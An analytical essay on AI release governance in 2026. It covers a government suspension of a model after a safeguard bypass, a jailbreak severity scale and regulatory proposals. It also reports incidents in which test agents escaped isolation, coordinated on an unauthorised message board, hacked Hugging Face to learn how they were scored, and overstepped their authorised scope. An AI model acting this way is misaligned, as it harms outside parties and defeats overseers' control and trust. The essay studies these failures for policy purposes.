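By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

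Anthropic's account changed slightly over those eighteen days. On the evening of the order, it described a small number of minor, already known flaws and did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. The code matters because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk work that Fable's classifiers should block.

The government's side is almost entirely missing. Anthropic says that the letter cited national security authorities without explaining the concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, although a jailbreak of Fable reveals nothing new about a product that had fewer safeguards. Officials may have worried more generally about foreigners using the underlying model, since Anthropic had just opened Mythos Preview to more organisations abroad, or they may have written the order broadly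 because they were in a hurry.

There is little independent expert opinion on the bypass itself. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the same government that stopped the model, but its assessment reached the public through Anthropic and concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the decision to suspend access.

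### Premature release or excessive recall

A successful bypass does not by itself make a release premature. If Anthropic's tests are right, this bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from older models, so fixing it before launch would have prevented very little harm. The fix also made Fable less useful for ordinary programming. The release could still have been premature because of a more serious jailbreak that nobody had found yet. Anthropic thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

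Anthropic also argues that the Amazon researchers got past only the outer part of its defences. Fable's classifiers are designed to block clearly harmful requests and high-risk security work, but they also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and says the reported technique falls within it.

The distinction is reasonable. A developer with a wide margin blocks more harmless requests, so people will find more ways to get one through. If the government treated each success as grounds for a recall, developers would have an incentive to narrow the margin. But Anthropic both draws the boundaries and decides which side a finding falls on. The exploit demonstration seems to belong to a category the company meant to block, even though other models could write it.

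On 12 June Anthropic claimed that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the standard is that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, the claim is close to correct, because by December 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Even if each recall ended with a repair, a model that ran for 30 days between suspensions and stayed offline for 18 days each time would be unavailable for more than a third of the year.

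However, nobody outside the government knows whether that was the standard. Officials may have applied a narrower rule, such as suspending a model if it is exceptionally good at cyberattacks and someone bypasses its safeguards within days of launch. Such a rule would have affected very few models in June 2026.

The government also had good reasons to be cautious that evening. It could not know how far the technique would reach, because attackers may be able to widen a jailbreak that at first works on only a few tasks. Anthropic itself would not offer the underlying model to the public without Fable's filters. Suspending a hosted model is easy to reverse, but the harm from a successful attack on a hospital may not be. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the model when it called the finding harmless.

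These are good reasons for a pause of a few days, but weaker reasons for the order the government chose. Anthropic says it had confirmed by that evening that other public models were equally capable, and officials could have checked this within days. A ban on foreign nationals does nothing about American criminals, and it locks out foreign engineers who might help fix the problem. Officials could instead have asked Anthropic to send every security request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 during the investigation, as Fable already did with blocked requests, and to leave all other uses alone.

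On the public evidence, the recall was therefore excessive. The loss was probably modest for most people, who had used Fable for only three days and still had the older models. Security teams that depended on Mythos 5 lost more. This judgement would change if the government had undisclosed evidence of a more serious jailbreak or of foreign misuse.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which contributed to the trouble in June. When Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to get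 its level.

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How much capability does the attacker gain? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One flaw | Many targets and techniques |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second attempt |
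| How easily can an attacker find the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the attacker gains no capability, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

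By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also have been CJS-0. The scale could not have stopped the government from acting, and it would have been irrelevant if the real concern was foreign access to the underlying model. But it would have given both sides a definite question to settle, whether other available tools could do the same thing, and anyone with those tools could have helped answer it.

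Like marginal risk, the scale can understate the danger when many developers release models one after another. The same jailbreak scores lower as stronger models become public, even if the total danger is growing. A score based on what a technique has produced so far can also be too low if researchers have tried it only on easy tasks. Assessors can raise a level when they think the score understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. This is a sensible precaution, but a government that wanted to stop a model could use it to reopen the argument. The companies whose products would be rated are also writing the scale, so a body with no product of its own to protect should check the scores.

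### Who can stop a release

A company can stop its own release faster than anyone else can, because it has all the test results and needs nobody's permission. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But competition discourages such restraint. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

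Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a launch, but at present they can usually only advise. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will achieve much unless a bad result has consequences.

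There may not be enough evaluators either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot establish. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For this to work, the number of auditors would have to grow rapidly, and somebody would have to oversee them.

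The Fable order showed that a government can act against a company's wishes, and an emergency order can take effect in one evening. But Anthropic had no published test to meet, no written reasons to answer, and no date when the order would expire. A regulator with set procedures could provide all three, though it would usually take longer. Like a drug regulator, it might also be too strict because it fears blame.

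A law could combine the two powers by allowing an emergency suspension of, say, 72 hours. The model would then return unless the regulator published reasons that the developer could challenge. Under such a law, Fable's suspension would have ended on 15 June unless the government had explained it. The regulator could keep sensitive details of the jailbreak secret and still say what kind of harm it feared.

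Legal powers to stop or reverse a release vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. American states have focused on transparency. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills. Transparency helps outsiders spot a danger, but it doesn't itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

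The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, supports outside auditing but is voluntary, so the government would need some other legal power to stop a release by a company that ignored it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled in Congress. He expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

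### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic supported giving government the power to stop dangerous models, including its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published two days before the Fable order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under the framework that Anthropic published with the essay, an agency could block a dangerous model or withdraw one already in use. Amodei compared this to aircraft inspection. After the recall, Anthropic repeated that officials should have this power, but under a law with fair and transparent procedures.

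On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for such a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) outline what each principle would involve.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
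| Testing and auditing | Require tests by a government agency or a licensed outside body, and let officials block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's at every frontier company |
| Speed limit | Require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | Let officials block a model that passes a capability threshold without meeting the matching standards for safety and security |

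Two of these principles would let officials stop a release, but they assign the burden of proof differently. Under the rule on testing, officials would have to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Under the rule on pacing, they could block a model that had reached a threshold until the developer met the required standard, even if nobody had shown an imminent danger. The pacing rule is stricter, and if officials set a threshold too low, they could hold back many useful models that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

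Much of the plan applies before release. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to check how well a company protects its model weights. An agency that could stop only public releases would have no authority over an unreleased model that a thief might copy from the company's computers.

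Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, so that states could make stricter rules in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that obeyed the safety rules but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused. This is useful because a developer could otherwise pass the required tests and ignore a danger they did not cover.

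Others consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and the world would lose the benefits. thezvi asks him whether he would still oppose a halt if every country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's position depends on foreign competition.

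### Altman and Brockman's proposals

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published theirs. OpenAI proposes two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, though society could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second, which is close to Amodei's idea of pacing, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

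They think that the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

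Testers can calculate perplexity without deciding which tasks are dangerous. But it depends on the text they choose and on how a model divides words into tokens, so laboratories would have to agree on both. It also reveals little about safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, so measuring how well that model predicts text could not show why only one was open to the public. An agent's tools can also make it more dangerous without improving its predictions. Regulators could therefore use perplexity to decide when to look more closely at a model, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release one.

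The essay proposes no numerical thresholds, no law, and no body to enforce the limits. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei's outline is much closer to something a legislature could debate.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Critics suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep smaller rivals out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established, wealthy companies could easily meet the requirements. The concern is reasonable because some compliance costs are about the same for any company. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.1% for one with $50 billion.

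Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Hot Air quotes a critic who disputes this because draft legislation that Anthropic has circulated in Congress sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 computing operations in training. The laws in California and New York set it at 10^26, and today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

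The critic is right that 10^25 is a low threshold, but computing power was only one condition in the framework Anthropic published in June. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover only developers that also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those conditions would exempt nearly every start-up, so the critic has a much stronger case if the draft legislation leaves them out. Even with them, a growing company might stay just below the limits to avoid the rules, and a well-funded newcomer might have to comply before it had earned anything.

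Anthropic withdrew Fable after a bad test result, but open-weight developers could not do the same with their models. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open weights above the threshold. That might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competition to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators should therefore decide openly whether to impose such a ban, and not leave it to the wording of a technical standard.

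The speed limit would apply when a company had built a significantly more capable model, so it would slow down whichever company was ahead. One person quoted by Hot Air accuses Anthropic of being behind and wanting its rivals to wait, but if Anthropic is ahead, the rule would slow Anthropic down.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Hot Air objects that the law would bind American companies while Chinese ones kept publishing strong models. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by as long, it would use up about half of a six-month lead. To slow China, Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond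 our control’*. Whether the plan preserves the American lead therefore depends partly on how well those controls work, and they would not affect models that Chinese companies have already published.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative says that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

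A firm that earns $1 billion from a client has a strong reason to keep that client happy, though none of this proves that an evaluator has hidden a problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry it should control. The licensing he proposes could answer much of that charge if the agency chose each company's evaluators, paid them from an industry-wide fee, and heard appeals from companies. A licence would do little to reassure a company's critics if the company still chose and paid its own evaluators.

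## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

Amodei wants the law to cover models that a company uses but has not released. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good reason to do so. AI agents that the company was testing broke into another business. The model mainly responsible had not been released, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the break-in.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

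OpenAI ran several of its models with reduced safeguards to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and it tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI used only internally, was mainly responsible.

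The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that agents from its own test were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

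The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. METR later concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. By either account, they seriously damaged an outside company's security without anyone asking them to.

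OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The agents had also got into other companies' systems.

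OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July for their 91-page outside review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included many of the key events, but the review left out most of the period in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem and stopped it. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of those two months, when the company missed the signs.

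### Accidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and declined to name the organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the earliest case dated from April. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

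Three organisations in 141,000 runs is one for every 47,000 runs. Many of the runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. But even a fault that occurs once in 50,000 runs will probably happen two or three times in a programme of this size. Companies that test their models more thoroughly also give them more chances to do damage, unless the isolation around the tests improves too.

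Google and Meta had similar accidents. Meta's Muse model broke into a company's systems during a test by the security firm Irregular, so using outside testers doesn't remove the danger. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

### What withholding leaves in place

Withholding a model deals with one danger very well and leaves several others almost untouched.

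| Danger | What withholding the model does | What else can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Removes nearly all of it | Classifiers, account checks and monitoring |
| Theft of the weights | Very little | Better security and fewer people with access |
| Accidents in testing or internal use | Nothing, if the company keeps running the model | Stronger isolation, and monitoring that can stop an agent |
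| Faults passed on to the next model | Nothing, if the model helps to build it | Time to study the model before it helps |

In 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report commissioned by the US State Department and based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff at the leading AI companies. According to the report, many technical employees privately thought their companies' security could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker.

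Defenses have probably improved since then, but Anthropic still considers its own security insufficient for the next generation of models. According to Mynavi News, it now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own where it can. Withholding a model can make its theft more harmful, because the thief would have a capability that most defenders have never been able to use or prepare for.

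A less familiar danger of internal use is that one model's faults may affect the next. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and check results, including in research on new models. A model with an unnoticed fault may write flawed training material for its successor or miss the same fault when checking that successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing models, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour would become much more important if models could build their own successors without people, a process called full recursive self-improvement.

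Models already speed up AI development considerably. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A model can therefore greatly affect the outside world before any customer uses it, by helping to produce more capable models.

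### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which makes the problem hard to correct.

A hypothetical example shows why neither extreme makes a good agent. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It meets no obstacles in 900 of them. In 60, it meets an obstacle, such as a missing file, that it can get around with permitted but laborious work. It could finish the other 40 only by exceeding its authority, for example by using someone else's password.

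| Agent | Finished within its limits | Finished by overstepping | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every obstacle | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Never stops | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| Tries every permitted route, then stops and reports | 960 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but gives up on 60 tasks it could have done. Customers would have to do those themselves and might switch to a more persistent rival. An agent that never stops finishes everything, but does something nobody authorised 40 times in 1,000. The third agent is clearly the best but is hard to train.

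Much of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. If the reward depends only on finishing, the agent that never stops scores 1,000, while the best agent scores only 960. The developer has to add a penalty for overstepping, but can apply it only when it catches the model doing so.

Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an unfinished one earns nothing, and the developer catches 20% of oversteps and deducts 10 points for each one caught. Finishing a task by a route that is certainly forbidden earns 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1 on average, so training discourages it. But it is often unclear whether a route is allowed. If a route has a 40% chance of being forbidden, taking it earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.2 on average, so training would encourage the agent to take it.

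The developer could raise the penalty to 100 points. Training would then discourage any route with more than a 5% chance of being forbidden, so the agent would give up on many routes that were 90% likely to be allowed. This is roughly the "laziness" that Jain described. Catching more oversteps would also make doubtful routes less attractive, just as raising the penalty does.

The better remedy is to reduce the doubt by stating an agent's limits more clearly and having the agent ask before it takes a doubtful step. Neither method is completely reliable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, treated an automated reply as permission to attack. The third agent in the table must also report honestly where it stopped, which GPT-6.2 does less reliably than its predecessor.

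OpenAI was probably right to hold back GPT-6.1. Customers lost little, because they already had GPT-6 Astra and got GPT-6.2 within two months, while an agent that oversteps its limits could have harmed people who had never used it. But outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because the decision depended on OpenAI's internal tests. Shelving the release also did not by itself limit how OpenAI's staff could use the model.

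### The November debate

By November some employees wanted to keep all of the strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate over this proposal within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community. Her sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that some were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Insiders disagreed about whether these problems could be solved.

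OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The Hugging Face intrusion supports Anthropic's argument, since the main model involved was internal.

The anonymous sources described models that outsiders cannot test, but the claim that unreleased models are hard to contain fits what the companies have admitted about their own accidents. Keeping a model internal makes sense if it is safe when trained staff use it but would help criminals. But if the company's own staff cannot control it, they should stop running it, or run it only under much tighter restrictions, until they can.

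### What Anthropic delayed

Six days after Mills' report, Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI. News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. The Associated Press story on WPXI's website mentions only a delay in training, while Eadicicco also reports a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by treating the two as a single six-week delay, but its quotations from the essay show that they were separate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", and in the next sentence described a delay to one model's internal use.

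| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Not given |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

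General releases were therefore paused too, for a different reason and without an end date. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that date or applied only to stronger models.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Small-scale research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

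A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Moving more than 100 people is better evidence of a real change than a gap in the training schedule, because it takes them away from building the next model.

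Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although the essay contained other news that may have pleased them. If a six-week delay does the company little harm, rivals have less excuse for refusing to delay.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During the wait, the model may help with safety and security research once the company has judged it safe to use internally. The delay is meant to give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

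If a company finished such a model every four months, a two-week wait would take up only about 12% of the cycle, and the company could keep using older models for capabilities research throughout. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would take up half to three-quarters of the cycle. Two weeks may not be enough to understand a fault, let alone repair it, since OpenAI failed to stop its agents' behaviour in the two months after it emerged.

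The exemption for safety work could also weaken the wait. A model that helps researchers find errors in training data makes the next model safer and more capable. Unless Anthropic publishes a rule for such cases, outsiders will not know how much research the 14-day wait delays. Still, the trial should show whether the company can enforce a wait on its own researchers, which would be useful to know before anyone makes a longer one compulsory.

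### Less misuse, but less scrutiny

The best argument for internal-only use is that it greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse a model. A company can vet its employees, record everything they do with the model and revoke access immediately. It doesn't need a classifier to pick out malicious users from among millions of strangers.

Some benefits of a withheld model can also reach the public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model that helped to write it. According to Mills and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some insiders would also let outsiders use parts of the strongest models through specialised products for business, science and mathematics.

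This works for proofs and perhaps for new medicines, but it cannot replace a tutor or a programmer's assistant, which people have to use themselves. It also lets the company decide which problems its best model is used on. A company that cannot sell a model will look for other ways to profit from it. Research on the next model is probably the most valuable of these, so restricting a model to internal use could encourage the kind of use that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

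Outsiders can hardly examine a model that only employees use, so they depend on what the company tells them. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a report's length therefore doesn't show how complete it is.

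Employees can supply some of the missing information. After the Axios investigation, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the people raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK. But many of the employees described in the State Department report thought they would lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. Evaluators inside the company are a more reliable source, if they can publish what they find. METR's review of Anthropic's research speed shows that a company can give evaluators this access without putting the model on sale.

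Internal-only use also widens the gap between what AI companies can do and what everyone else can do. Suppose the public always gets a model six months after the company's staff. If progress inside the company doubles in speed, the public will be twice as far behind in capability, even though the delay is still six months. Hospitals and software makers would have to prepare for dangers they could not observe, and legislators would have to write rules for systems they had never seen.

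Keeping a model internal is easiest to justify as a temporary measure, while the company fixes a particular fault and outside evaluators can examine the model. A permanent policy would need much stronger evidence, showing that the company could control the model and that no limited form of release would be safe enough.

### The pause in genetic research

Biologists once stopped research itself, which goes further than withholding a product. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about experiments that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

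In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research in the United States, issued rules based on these ideas. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not occur.

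The pause worked partly because it covered only a few kinds of experiment, lasted about seven months and allowed other genetic research to continue. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money that a funding agency could withhold. Scientists also had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, since they built their careers on publishing results. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique, and Genentech, the first major company to do so, was not founded until 1976.

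AI shares one of these advantages, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but it lacks most of the others. The companies pay for the work themselves and compete for customers, and Anthropic's stock market debut in November alone raised $81 billion. Companies can also gain a great deal from research they never publish, so a rival could break a pause without outsiders noticing. Berg himself warned in *Nature* in 2008 that this kind of agreement would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

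Dangerous research is also harder to separate from the rest in AI than it was in biology. Biologists could avoid tumour viruses and continue with other work, but the training that makes a model better at repairing software also tends to make it better at attacking software. The biologists also had a promising way to contain their experiments, whereas models at four of the largest AI developers escaped from test environments in 2026.

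A comparable pause in AI would therefore need outside inspectors to confirm that every leading company had stopped, although the biologists' pause worked without them. It would also need an agreed condition for restarting. At Asilomar, scientists from many institutions agreed on that condition together, and a public agency turned it into public rules. Anthropic, by contrast, will restart pretraining when it is satisfied with its own progress. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that it had reached that point.
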